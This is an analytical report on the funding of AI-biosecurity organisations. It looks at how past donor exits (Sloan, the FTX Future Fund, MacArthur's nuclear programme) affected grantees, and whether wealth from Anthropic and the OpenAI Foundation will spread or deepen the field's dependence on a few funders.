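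Private organisations wrote the first voluntary screening software in the mid-2000s, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*. For nearly two decades afterwards, companies and advisers asked governments to specify which sequences suppliers should look for, but no government did so in enough detail. The consortium, with donors' help, took up that task only in 2024, so its funding can't be the reason governments neglected it before then.

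The dates support the donors' claim that a demonstration comes first less well. The White House published its original framework on 29 April 2024, according to ASPR, and IBBIS released the Common Mechanism in May. Officials may have known the tool was coming, because NTI had been working since 2019 on the project that became IBBIS, but they didn't wait for proof that it worked in ordinary use.

The later record is more favourable to the donors. The consortium has briefed NIST, the White House science office, the British government and the European Commission. IBBIS reports that regulators are building its standards into their own and using its test sets to work out how to check suppliers' tools. NIST's new duties closely resemble the work that donors had paid the consortium to start.

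Yet IBBIS lists companies, Sentinel Bio and Founders Pledge as the consortium's funders, and no government. Public bodies have started to use the work without paying for it, as the critics would expect. Donors could pay in full for new research while reducing their share of routine upkeep on a published schedule, perhaps by matching a smaller part of industry dues each year. If NIST still depends on donor-funded test sets when the American rules take full effect in October 2027, it will be hard to call the donors' money a temporary demonstration.

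## What happens when a major funder leaves

A charity that loses its main donor can usually keep going for a while on its savings. Whether it survives depends on how long those savings last and how quickly anyone else decides to help.

### How long the savings last

Imagine an organisation that spends $5 million a year, gets 70% of that from one donor and holds $2 million in reserve. When the donor leaves, the organisation loses $3.5 million a year, or about $292,000 a month. The other 30% still comes in, so the reserve only has to cover the gap:

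months covered = reserve / (monthly spending − remaining monthly income)

The answer is just under seven months, but it changes a good deal with the circumstances:

| What happens | How long the money lasts |
|---|---|
| The donor stops paying and nothing else changes | 6.9 months |
| The organisation can't use half its reserve | 3.4 months |
| It immediately cuts its spending by a fifth | 9.6 months |
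| A new donor gives $1.75 million a year from the start | 13.7 months |
| The departing donor pays for one more full year | 18.9 months |

In practice the director has less time than this. She needs to keep some money for severance pay and rent, so she may have to start laying people off after three or four months. Some of her best researchers may have taken other jobs by then. The 70% share is realistic, since Open Philanthropy expected in 2017 to provide about two-thirds of the Johns Hopkins center's budget.

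### Sloan's planned exit

Sloan's grantees could foresee its departure from biosecurity because it habitually left a field after ten years. It had spent an average of $4.4 million a year, including grants for Ready.gov, the American government's emergency preparedness campaign, and the Fink report, a National Academies study of how to prevent the misuse of biotechnology.

When the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation left biosecurity, government money was plentiful and its grantees could apply for that instead. The foundation says federal biodefence funding grew by more than 2,000% between 2000 and 2010, partly because its programme had drawn attention to the threat. The attacks of 11 September 2001 and the anthrax letters probably explain much more of the increase than the programme does.

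The Pittsburgh centre survived largely on government money, which Open Philanthropy later said had made it less candid. Open Philanthropy was justifying its own grant at the time, so it had a reason to stress the problem. But the claim is plausible, and it means an organisation can survive a donor's departure and still lose some independence.

### The collapse of the Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund, part of the charitable arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, gave no notice. It opened in February 2022 and hoped to spend up to $1 billion that year (Howcroft, 2023, *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*). By June it had put $132 million into 262 grants and investments. FTX went bankrupt in November, and the fund's staff resigned, warning that many grantees would probably never receive the money they had been promised.

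CryptoRank's *Academic world in panic as collapse of FTX leaves grants in jeopardy*, which repeats figures from Reuters, reports that at least 20 researchers at leading universities had won more than $100,000 each in grants. Korbinian Kettnaker, a doctoral student at Cambridge, had to drop out when his funding fell through.

Grantees who had already been paid had to worry about clawback, in which those winding up a bankrupt company try to recover some of its earlier payments and share them among its creditors. The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse* describes a rule covering payments made in the 90 days before the bankruptcy. American law can also allow recovery of gifts that an insolvent company made up to two years before bankruptcy, so older grants weren't necessarily safe. In February 2023 FTX asked recipients of its payments to return them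 by the end of the month, but didn't mention the Future Fund or its grantees.

Grantees who had spent the money on salaries could not easily pay it back, and those who still had it would take a risk by spending it. Some tried to return their grants before a court could order them to. For the invented organisation above, setting aside $1 million in case of a clawback would cut its seven months of funding to three and a half.

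Returning the money could be slow even for a willing grantee. The Bankman-Fried family foundation, separate from the Future Fund, had funded biosecurity reporting at ProPublica, an American newsroom. ProPublica promised in 2022 to return the money but first had to find out who should receive it. It reached an agreement with FTX's debtors in November 2023. The deadline for new lawsuits has since passed, according to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, though one commenter there thought grantees outside the United States might still face claims under their own countries' laws.

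In *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees*, Open Philanthropy invited grantees who had lost funding to apply for help if they worked on biosecurity, AI risk or building the effective altruism community. This helped them but also made the field's biggest donor more dominant. An organisation that had received half its money from Open Philanthropy and half from the departed funder went from two effective funders to one.

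### MacArthur's exit from nuclear security

The closest parallel in another weapons field is the MacArthur Foundation's departure from nuclear security. There too, a few think tanks and campaign groups try to prevent a rare catastrophe with money from a handful of donors. MacArthur, a large Chicago foundation, set up its international security programme in 1984. From 2015 it concentrated on a "big bet", an attempt to end the production of nuclear weapons material and eliminate existing stocks.

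The MacArthur Foundation's *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity* says the foundation closed the programme because consultants concluded that the strategy had no clear path to its goals in the time allowed. Staff emailed grantees in February 2021 to say that the foundation was winding it down, earlier than planned. John Tierney, who ran the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, said he didn't think anyone he knew in the field had expected it, according to Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down*.

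A donor may be right to leave. John Palfrey, MacArthur's president, argued that a foundation must end some programmes to respond to new problems or support new groups. In comments on Todd's *Here's the funding gap that gets me the most emotionally worked up*, a member of the charity SoGive recalled hearing a minority of experts say that MacArthur had achieved too little for its money, and that some "creative destruction" might bring in fresh ideas. Another commenter replied that the consultants had assessed only the bet on weapons material and had warned against applying their findings to the whole field.

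That commenter thought internal politics at MacArthur had mattered more than results. Emma Belcher, who had led the nuclear programme, left in 2020, the year of the review that ended it. The timing doesn't prove that her departure led to the closure, but a programme is easier to close when its main advocate has gone. AI-bio organisations face the same risk, because Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team is very small and one person has led much of its thinking.

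#### How much of the field depended on MacArthur

Estimates of MacArthur's share of private nuclear funding range from about a third to almost 60%. Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, put it at about $15 million a year out of $47 million, or 32%, between 2014 and 2020. Longview Philanthropy cites one estimate of 54% for 2018 and another of 45%, while The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Are an Ever-Present Danger* says nearly 60% for 2021.

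Some of the disagreement probably comes from timing. If a foundation awards three years of funding at once, its share looks large that year and small for the next two. An average over several years is a better guide to what grantees lost. The average in Toma's paper is consistent with the MacArthur Foundation's own total of $100.8 million for the same seven years.

MacArthur's one-third share of the money may also understate how much some grantees depended on it. Toma found that some had few other major funders, while others had several and could keep operating without MacArthur.

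#### The final grants

MacArthur spent about another $30 million over three years, at roughly two-thirds of its earlier yearly rate. Of that, ten established organisations shared $12.8 million in flexible support, and the rest mostly paid for new research and bringing new people into the field. Rachel Bronson, who ran the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, told Inside Philanthropy that she was grateful for three years to prepare, but that the exit was still disruptive.

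The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024), based on interviews with 68 people, reports that nearly half of the ten organisations had found some replacement money, though the amount could be very small. Most were anxious but hopeful. A couple were confident, and a couple thought their organisation or the whole field was in crisis. Grantees may have been polite to consultants MacArthur had hired, especially as some hoped it would come back.

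A few grantees said that women and people of colour who had recently joined the field were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions. This partly undid MacArthur's work, since it had used $5.5 million of its final funding to bring a wider range of people into the field.

The effects on individual organisations varied. Tierney's centre was stable because it had never depended on MacArthur for a large part of its budget. The Arms Control Association had been getting $400,000 in general support, and its *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks* asked readers to help replace the money. N Square, a network MacArthur had backed, considered merging with another group or spinning off some programmes.

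MacArthur did not cause every closure at the time. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, shut its nuclear programme in 2023, which the Las Vegas Sun (2023) linked to donors moving their money to climate change.

#### The replacement that collapsed

In 2022 the funding gap looked manageable. Toma expected a shortfall of about $5 million a year once MacArthur's last grants ran out, and Founders Pledge's *Explaining a small PPF grant on nuclear security* estimated more than $7 million. Both estimates accounted for Longview's entry into the field, and Toma expected Longview to give around $10 million a year. Longview had hired Carl Robichaud, an experienced nuclear grantmaker, to help lead the work.

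Much of that $10 million was supposed to come from the Future Fund. After FTX collapsed, Longview had only about $500,000 for nuclear policy in 2023, according to Todd. Open Philanthropy had meanwhile raised its standard for new grants and chosen to focus on AI safety and biosecurity. Todd estimates that MacArthur's exit cut private nuclear funding from $50 million a year to $30 million. That $20 million loss is four times what Toma had expected, although the two estimates may not count the same grants.

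A larger replacement came only in April 2025, when a consortium of five donors, including Longview and Founders Pledge, promised up to $10.2 million (Carnegie Corporation of New York, *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announced*, 2025). *Reclaiming Relevance* (Persbo and Seyle, 2025) explains that the consortium would initially run for two years and that each donor would keep control over its own grants. That is up to about $5 million a year, a third of what MacArthur used to give, and some of it may not have been new money, because Carnegie and Longview already funded nuclear work.

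Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) reports 12 grants worth $5.44 million, chosen from nearly 500 applications. Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* describes more than $68 million in proposals as promising, so the donors could pay for only about 8% of that work. The first awards came nine months after the announcement, so an organisation with seven months of savings could have closed while it waited.

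### Where the next money comes from

Grantees may struggle to replace the money from other foundations, which have their own priorities and often prefer to fund defined projects. Three of the consortium's 12 grants, for example, are about nuclear weapons or conflict in space. A think tank that used MacArthur's flexible money to pay its rent and senior staff can't cover those costs with a grant for a study of satellites, unless the new donor also contributes to them.

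Foundations can also leave one after another. Persbo and Seyle cite a count of foundations making grants in international security that fell from 75 in 1984 to 55 in 1988 and 25 in 1994. Ford and the W. Alton Jones Foundation left in the following decade. Hewlett ran a nuclear programme from 2008 to 2014, and ORS Impact's *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation's Nuclear Security Initiative* (2015) notes that the programme was meant to be temporary but began without an end date.

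Many nuclear groups turned to governments as these donors left, but government funding declined too. Government contracts can pay for laboratory work, testing and training on a scale that few donors can match, but they are a poor way to pay for criticism of the government. Toma makes this point about nuclear policy, where the United States spends $63.4 billion a year, more than 1,000 times as much as private donors, but still needs outsiders to check its plans. In AI-bio, an agency might hire a think tank to test screening software, but it is unlikely to pay for a report on its own missed deadlines. Public health agencies facing budget cuts may be unable to pay for either.

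AI developers and DNA suppliers will pay for work they can use, such as a test of a new model or help with screening customers. They have much less reason to fund a campaign for rules that would cost them money, or an investigation that might show their safeguards don't work. Semafor's *Tech IPOs set up windfall for effective-altruist philanthropy* (2026) reports that new fortunes from AI may bring effective altruist causes tens of billions of dollars, but company founders and staff may have some of the same reluctance to fund work that could hurt their companies.

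Fees work best when one customer gets most of the benefit. If the invented organisation charged $50,000 for each model test, it would need 70 tests a year to replace its lost $3.5 million, before counting the extra cost of running them. Few developers need that many, and advice to a legislature would bring in no fees.

A merger can save on rent and administration, but it doesn't bring in new funding. If two organisations like the one above merged and cut their combined $10 million budget by a tenth, they would still be short by $6 million a year. Legislators and journalists would also have one fewer independent group to consult, and the merged organisation might find it easiest to let go of staff with unpopular views.

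Some organisations should close. Toma, who had shut one down herself, criticises donors who keep a favourite grantee on "philanthropic life-support", giving it too little money to do its job well. A planned closure can at least give staff time to publish unfinished work and pass on useful data.

### What makes an exit less damaging

| Departure | Money | Notice | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
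| Sloan, 2010 | $44.1 million over ten years | Usually left a subject after ten years | More government money, but little private money until 2016 |
| FTX Future Fund, 2022 | $132 million in its first few months | None | Open Philanthropy invited stranded grantees to apply |
| MacArthur, 2023 | About $15 million a year from 2014 to 2020 | Nearly three years | A small Longview fund, then the $10.2 million consortium |

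Private nuclear funding fell sharply even though MacArthur did far more for its grantees than the Future Fund could. Grantees who get good notice have time to look for money, but they may not find another donor. Sloan's grantees were luckier because the government had already become a large funder of biodefence.

The best protection against losing a major funder is a second donor that is unlikely to fail at the same time or for the same reason. Longview looked like an independent replacement for MacArthur until it lost the money it had expected from FTX. AI-bio organisations with several catastrophic-risk donors should ask where each donor's money originally comes from, and how many of those fortunes would shrink if technology shares fell.

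A main donor could encourage a grantee to find other funders by covering no more than half of its budget. This would be hard on a new organisation that nobody else wants to fund, and a strict limit might close useful projects that it was meant to protect. The donor could instead lower its share gradually once the organisation has results to show.

Donors can also help grantees build reserves, though some dislike seeing their money sit in a bank account. An organisation that has to spend everything each year is less able to turn down a bad contract or survive a donor changing its mind. An extra $1.5 million, less than half of one year's grant, would extend the invented organisation's savings from seven months to a year.

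The MacArthur Foundation's evaluation recommends that funders plan their exit from the start, avoid ambiguous messages to grantees, and keep coordinating with the funders that remain. A donor could put a minimum notice period in its first grant agreement and promise a final grant if it leaves. The Future Fund's grantees found that such promises are only as reliable as the donor's finances.

An emergency fund could help when a donor leaves without warning. Founders Pledge runs the Patient Philanthropy Fund, which invests money for future needs, and has named a major funder's exit from biosecurity as one possible use. When MacArthur left, the fund was considering a grant of only $1,500 to $2,000. Staff thought that would be mostly symbolic for a group working on nuclear risk, so they helped pay for Toma's research into the gap. A fund that could rescue several AI-bio organisations would need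 many millions.

### Spending down the Moskovitz–Tuna fortune

Moskovitz and Tuna plan to give away nearly all their wealth in their lifetimes, so their funding will eventually end. Tuna told Stanford PACS that they were approaching "a spend-down rate", the level of giving at which a fortune shrinks on schedule. She gave no end date and did not describe how Coefficient Giving would wind down a programme.

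How long a couple's money lasts depends on their giving and their investments. Suppose they have $10 billion that earns 5% a year after inflation. They could give away $500 million a year indefinitely. At $700 million a year the money would last about 26 years, and at $1 billion about 14. If their investments lost half their value and they kept giving $1 billion a year, they would run out in six years.

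Moskovitz and Tuna are in their early forties, so the planned end could be decades away. A more immediate consequence is that their giving can't keep growing quickly unless their fortune does. Grantees who hire staff expecting biosecurity spending to keep rising as it has since 2024 could be in trouble even if it levels off.

There is a good argument for spending quickly anyway. If the next few years of AI progress are the most dangerous, masks and better screening will do more good now than in 2045, and holding money back to keep grantees funded in the long term would be a mistake. A donor who believes this should still tell grantees which costs it expects to cover only while it is spending quickly, so they can use short contracts for that work and protect the staff they will need afterwards.

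Tuna says that nearing the spend-down rate has let Coefficient Giving work with more donors, but its biosecurity page lists only one partner, Good Ventures. New donors would make the fund less dependent on one fortune. But if they all relied on the same staff to choose grants, a grantee could still lose all of them when the staff changed their minds.

This kind of partial exit may be the most likely. Coefficient Giving gave detection and diagnostics lower priority in 2026 while its total biosecurity spending was rising. The OpenAI Foundation supported SecureBio's detection work, but a smaller group working on diagnostics might have had no other funder to ask.

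AI-bio organisations could ask Coefficient Giving for a year's notice and a final grant before it drops a subject. This would cost the funder little if it left one subject at a time. If it left biosecurity altogether, a final year at the 2026 rate would cost more than $150 million, so it would have to set the money aside well before leaving.

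## Whether wealth from AI companies spreads or deepens the dependence

The AI industry is the most likely source of new donors for AI-bio. Shares in Anthropic and OpenAI have made some founders, many employees and one foundation very rich on paper, and they have promised to give much of that wealth away. But they may not fulfill those pledges, and the shares could lose value before anyone sells them. Few of the resulting grants have reached biosecurity so far.

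### Anthropic's founders, employees and fund

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at a record value of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, values that pledge at $112 billion at the listing price, which implies that the founders own about 9% of the company. If the share price fell by a tenth, the pledge would be worth about $11 billion less.

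Many of Anthropic's 5,300 employees also own shares. When they donate some, the company adds more, known as Class N stock. Olson (2026) reported in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that early hires could have each donated share matched with three more, so a $1 million gift became $4 million for charity. Anthropic says about half its staff take part in donation matching. Other shareholders bear the cost, and Weinberg, in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, found an expense for the matching in the figures Anthropic gave to prospective investors.

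The money will take time to arrive. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. They may then use a donor-advised fund, a charitable account that gives the donor a tax deduction immediately but has no deadline for passing the money on.

Anthropic itself will also commit 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund if stockholders approve (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). That stake would be worth $75 billion at the listing value. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a set baseline. If the baseline were $1.5 trillion, growth to $2.25 trillion would let the board raise the fund's stake to 7%, or about $158 billion.

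The fund will be a company wholly owned by Anthropic, so it can pay people directly as well as give to charities. Anthropic gives the example of helping workers whose jobs AI disrupts. It has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, so an AI-bio group campaigning for a screening law would need another donor to pay for its lobbying.

### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, owns 26% of OpenAI and can appoint the company's board. Olson values its stake at about $130 billion, while Ransohoff's *The third wave of American philanthropy* (2026) puts it at about $220 billion. The first figure implies that OpenAI is worth $500 billion and the second $850 billion, so the lower one is probably based on an older valuation.

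The foundation has promised to spend at least $1 billion within about a year, and $25 billion over a longer period, on life sciences and a programme called AI Resilience. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba lists biological threats first among the programme's four areas, ahead of cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. Zaremba wants defences that work against any pathogen, including protective equipment, cleaner indoor air, earlier detection and medical countermeasures. This plan closely resembles Snyder-Beattie's four pillars.

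When Zaremba wrote, the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in AI Resilience grants across all four areas. The clearest biosecurity grant is the $17.2 million for SecureBio's detection work, which may be part of that total.

The OpenAI Foundation's health grants are larger. It announced $100 million for life sciences in April, starting with Alzheimer's disease, and *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) describes more than $125 million for scientific datasets. One of the dataset projects will publish records from failed drug programmes. Its lead organiser is the president of 1Day Sooner, which Open Philanthropy also funded. Better data could eventually help scientists develop medicines against a new pathogen, but counting these grants as AI-bio would greatly exaggerate the field's new money. The foundation has also given $50 million to community groups, according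 to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*.

OpenAI, the company, spends its own money on biosecurity. Its grant to NTI came from a round in which, Scientific American reported, 14 organisations shared $1 million, an average of about $71,000 each. Each could also receive up to $1 million in credits for OpenAI's models. Larger sums have gone to start-ups. Code Mastery Centre's *OpenAI leads $15M investment in AI biosecurity startup* (2025) repeats a Reuters report that OpenAI led Red Queen Bio's $15 million round and backed Valthos, a biosecurity software company that raised $30 million. OpenAI could profit from these investments, and the totals don't show how much it contributed.

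### Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab

A large commitment from an AI company can be very different from a grant. OpenAI has promised the British government's new lab £100 million in credits and model access, and Anthropic has promised up to £100 million, including technical support. These contributions make up as much as two-thirds of the lab's advertised £300 million, but the companies are not providing any of the cash.

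Part of OpenAI's contribution comes through a programme it launched in May. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes the programme as giving vetted developers and US government partners access to GPT-Rosalind, one of its models. Credits may cost a company much less than their face value if it has spare computing power.

Stan (2026) points out in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that the government had not named a director, a site or a start date, or said how long its own £100 million should last. Spread over five years, it would come to £20 million a year.

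The lab's conflict of interest is milder than a testing group's would be, because its main job won't be judging its sponsors' models. The risk is that the lab builds its tools around one company's model and finds them expensive to replace when the credits run out. Having two suppliers should help, and the Cabinet Office says Google DeepMind may also provide access to its models.

### Where the $37 billion forecast comes from

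Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, estimated in May 2026 that AI wealth could add about $37 billion a year to American philanthropy. She added up three pools of assets and assumed that the donors would want to spend 10% a year:

| Pool | Her calculation | Assets |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% of $850 billion | About $220 billion |
| Anthropic's founders | 80% of a 13% stake in a $900 billion company | About $90 billion |
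| Anthropic's employees | An earlier estimate of their charitable accounts, raised as the company's value grew | About $60 billion |
| Total | | About $370 billion |

Ten per cent of $370 billion is $37 billion. Berger's figure of roughly $40 billion a year is a rounded result from the same model, so it does not independently confirm her estimate.

Some of her inputs are already out of date. The founders seem to own a smaller share of Anthropic than she assumed, but the company is worth so much more that the value of their pledge has grown from $90 billion to $112 billion. Her total also leaves out the Public Benefit Fund, which Anthropic announced five months later.

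The spending rate is much less certain. Ransohoff thought 10% was fairly cautious because foundations pay out 5–9% a year on average and donor-advised funds 20–25%. In Asterisk's discussion, Rob Reich replied that rich people have usually given only 1–1.5% a year, even after earlier booms. He also warned that a high average for donor-advised funds can hide individual accounts that pay out nothing for decades.

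| Yearly spending rate | Giving from $370 billion | Giving if the assets lost 60% of their value |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5%, the top of Reich's range | $5.6 billion | $2.2 billion |
| 5%, the usual minimum for American private foundations | $18.5 billion | $7.4 billion |
| 10%, Ransohoff's assumption | $37 billion | $14.8 billion |
| 20%, near the average for donor-advised funds | $74 billion | $29.6 billion |

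The OpenAI Foundation holds nearly 60% of the assets, so the forecast implies that it will spend $22 billion a year. It has committed $1 billion for about the first year, which is less than 0.5% of Ransohoff's value for its stake. New foundations need time to hire staff, and its spending may increase. Berger suspects that it will eventually have to pay out 5% a year, or $11 billion. But for the next year or two, the forecast total of $37 billion a year looks much too high.

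Experienced philanthropy advisers have doubts as well. *The Third Wave of American Philanthropy?* (Hughes-Smith, 2026) cites the record of the Giving Pledge, a promise by billionaires to give away most of their wealth, as a reason not to rely on the numbers. Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* (2026) notes that people predict a flood of new charitable money every few years, and it expects this one to change less than its promoters think.

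The forecast could also be too low. Ransohoff calculated that giving might approach $100 billion a year if both companies doubled in value and donors spent 15%. Reich is sceptical about the spending rate but accepts that people who expect AI to transform the world within ten years have a strong reason to give their money away before then.

### How little is meant for biosecurity

| Source | Kind of money | Amount | What is known to be for biosecurity |
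|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's founders | Pledge | $112 billion at the listing price | No amount specified |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Planned transfer of shares | $75 billion at a $1.5 trillion valuation | No amount specified |
| OpenAI Foundation | Shares it owns | $130–220 billion | No amount specified |
| OpenAI Foundation | Spending promised for about one year | At least $1 billion | An unspecified part |
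| OpenAI Foundation | Grant to SecureBio | $17.2 million | All of it |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, for the British lab | Credits, model access and support | Up to £200 million | All of it |
| British government | Public money | £100 million | All of it |

The rows can't be added together, because the OpenAI Foundation's grants come out of its assets and credits are not cash. The largest amounts also have the weakest connection to biosecurity.

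Other causes are also competing for the money. Pollard spoke to charities that hope for gifts to fight extreme poverty or improve the lives of wild animals. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said at least one Anthropic co-founder would soon donate to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for American children.

Even so, a tiny share of this money could greatly increase biosecurity funding. If donors gave $37 billion a year, 0.4% of it would roughly match everything Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team had directed in 2026 by September. A few rich employees interested in pandemics could provide that much, but the field could also get almost nothing if the new donors prefer other causes.

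### The hopeful case

AI-bio groups could gain a large funder that doesn't depend on Coefficient Giving for money or advice, which they have rarely had. Berger expects new donors to defer to organisations like his "well under 50 percent" of the time, and doesn't expect the OpenAI Foundation to defer at all. SecureBio's detection grant is early evidence that he is right, because detection had been a lower priority for Coefficient Giving.

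Individual donors could add more variety. If half of Anthropic's employees give through the matching programme and one in a hundred of those cares about biosecurity, the field would gain about 26 donors. Some might support a diagnostics project or a sceptical researcher that a large grantmaker had rejected. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told Pollard that effective altruists had learned not to depend too heavily on one funder, and he expected medium-sized donors to be especially important.

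A second large funder would also make criticism less risky, since an analyst afraid of offending Coefficient Giving might speak more freely if she could apply elsewhere. This works only if the second funder is big enough. If the OpenAI Foundation spent a quarter of its $130 million on biosecurity and Coefficient Giving spent $150 million, the effective number of funders between the two would be only 1.4, and it would reach two only if they gave equal amounts.

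### The same advisers

Critics expect the new donors to rely on established experts. Pirate Wires' *Misanthropic Altruism* (2026) predicts that AI company employees will turn to a small group of organisations linked to effective altruism, including Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy, and that these organisations will become "very powerful, very quickly".

Reich, who recommends Coefficient Giving to new donors, thinks few of them can give effectively and spend their money within their lifetimes without hiring a large staff of their own.

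Many personal connections already link Anthropic and Coefficient Giving. Smith describes Coefficient Giving as a favourite of Anthropic's executives. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is Karnofsky's brother-in-law and wrote about his own donations on GiveWell's blog in 2010. Berger told Smith that his organisation is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and that he has basically no idea how much Anthropic's employees will give.

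The OpenAI Foundation has recruited from the same circle. Jacob Trefethen, who leads its life sciences programme, oversaw more than $500 million in science and health grants at Coefficient Giving, according to the foundation. Joshua Monrad of Sentinel Bio advises the foundation on biosecurity. In September 2026 the foundation announced that Paul Christiano, a former adviser to Open Philanthropy, had joined its board.

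Counting donors would treat Coefficient Giving, Sentinel Bio and the OpenAI Foundation as three separate sources of judgement, even when one person had advised two of them. The people who advise these funders may still disagree about a great deal.

Even if Berger is right about limited deference, Coefficient Giving could still become far more powerful. Under Ransohoff's assumptions, Anthropic's founders and employees would give about $15 billion a year. If they let Coefficient Giving direct a fifth of that, it would direct $3 billion a year from them alone, more than the $2 billion it expects to give away from all sources in 2026. Its influence over a small field like AI-bio could grow even if its share of AI philanthropy fell.

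### The same shares

Suppose an organisation has five donors. Each owns $10 million in AI shares and gives it 10% of the shares' value every year, so it receives $5 million. Its effective number of funders is five, which is higher than for any organisation in the earlier calculations.

AI shares then fall by 60%. Each donor's holding drops to $4 million and each yearly gift to $400,000. The organisation still has five equal donors, so its effective number of donors is still five, but it now gets $2 million a year. If it had $2 million in savings and kept spending at the old rate, the savings would last eight months.

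| Donors before the fall | Effective number | Income before | Income after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five equal donors, all with AI shares | 5 | $5 million | $2 million |
| Two equal donors, one with AI shares | 2 | $5 million | $3.5 million |
| Five equal donors, one with AI shares | 5 | $5 million | $4.4 million |

Two donors with different kinds of wealth protect the organisation better than five with the same kind. Real donors may not cut their gifts in proportion to their losses, and some would give more in an emergency. Others might stop giving entirely, as the Future Fund did when FTX collapsed.

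TNW applies this worry to the groups that check AI companies' work. It argues that a crash in AI shares would shrink the budget for scrutiny just as the need for scrutiny grew. Whether the need would grow depends on why the shares crashed. If investors sold because AI had stopped improving, the biological risk could be lower than donors had feared. But if they sold because someone had used a model to help cause an outbreak, AI-bio groups would lose money when people needed them most.

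Donors can reduce the danger by selling some shares early and holding the proceeds in safer assets. They can also promise a fixed sum for several years. In the example, each donor could keep paying $1 million a year for four years after the crash, even if the shares never recovered. Coefficient Giving's rule about giving away its shares doesn't reduce this danger, because it doesn't cover other donors' shares.

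Money from outside the industry is particularly useful for the same reason. The British government's £100 million doesn't depend on Anthropic's share price. The Hewlett Foundation's older fortune should also be less exposed to the industry, although like most large endowments it probably includes some technology shares.

Depending on one industry can create conflicts of interest even when share prices are rising. The OpenAI Foundation funds SecureBio's detection work and also appoints the board of OpenAI, whose models SecureBio tests. SecureBio made clear that the grant would not affect what it says about any company's models, and reports that the foundation fully agreed. Restricting the grant to detection also helps, because the foundation isn't paying for the tests. But if SecureBio's managers publish a harsh report on OpenAI, they will know that a large part of their detection budget depends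 on the foundation renewing the grant.

### Whether AI-bio groups can use the money

Ransohoff thinks the main shortage will be of organisations. She calculates that $50 billion a year would pay for 67 organisations the size of Coefficient Giving in 2025, or 5,000 policy groups like the Institute for Progress. Kumar Garg of Renaissance Philanthropy, which matches donors with scientific projects, also told Pollard that spending charitable money is hard. But an opinion article in Fortune (2026) calls it a misconception that existing non-profits lack the talent and speed to use so much money.

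Both views may be right about different causes. A charity that gives cash to poor families can grow quickly because millions of people need the same thing. AI-bio work is harder to expand because far fewer people can do it. Scharfman and Strahle argue that the necessary defences exist but lack teams to deploy them. If Snyder-Beattie is right that fewer than 100 people work full-time on strategies for the worst cases, an extra $150 million a year would be more than $1.5 million for each of them.

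Equipment can absorb money much faster than research can. Snyder-Beattie's mask stockpile and detection system could use hundreds of millions of dollars, mostly through contracts with manufacturers and laboratories. Reich suggests funding universities, which he thinks could absorb $100 million or even $1 billion fairly quickly. Universities already have laboratories and students, as the Virginia trial shows, but they would still need to find scientists who want to work on biosecurity.

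Organisations can prepare before the money comes. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households by mobile phone, has already raised investment for a supply of phones costing about $15 each, so that a shortage won't hold it back. AI-bio groups could train laboratory staff and test mask suppliers during the winter, before most Anthropic employees can sell their shares.

Growing too fast would be dangerous for grantees. The OpenAI Foundation's grant to SecureBio is four times what SecureBio received in contributions in 2023. A group that doubled its staff after a good year for AI shares might have to dismiss half of them if the shares fell. Hiring more slowly and keeping part of any windfall in cash would be safer.
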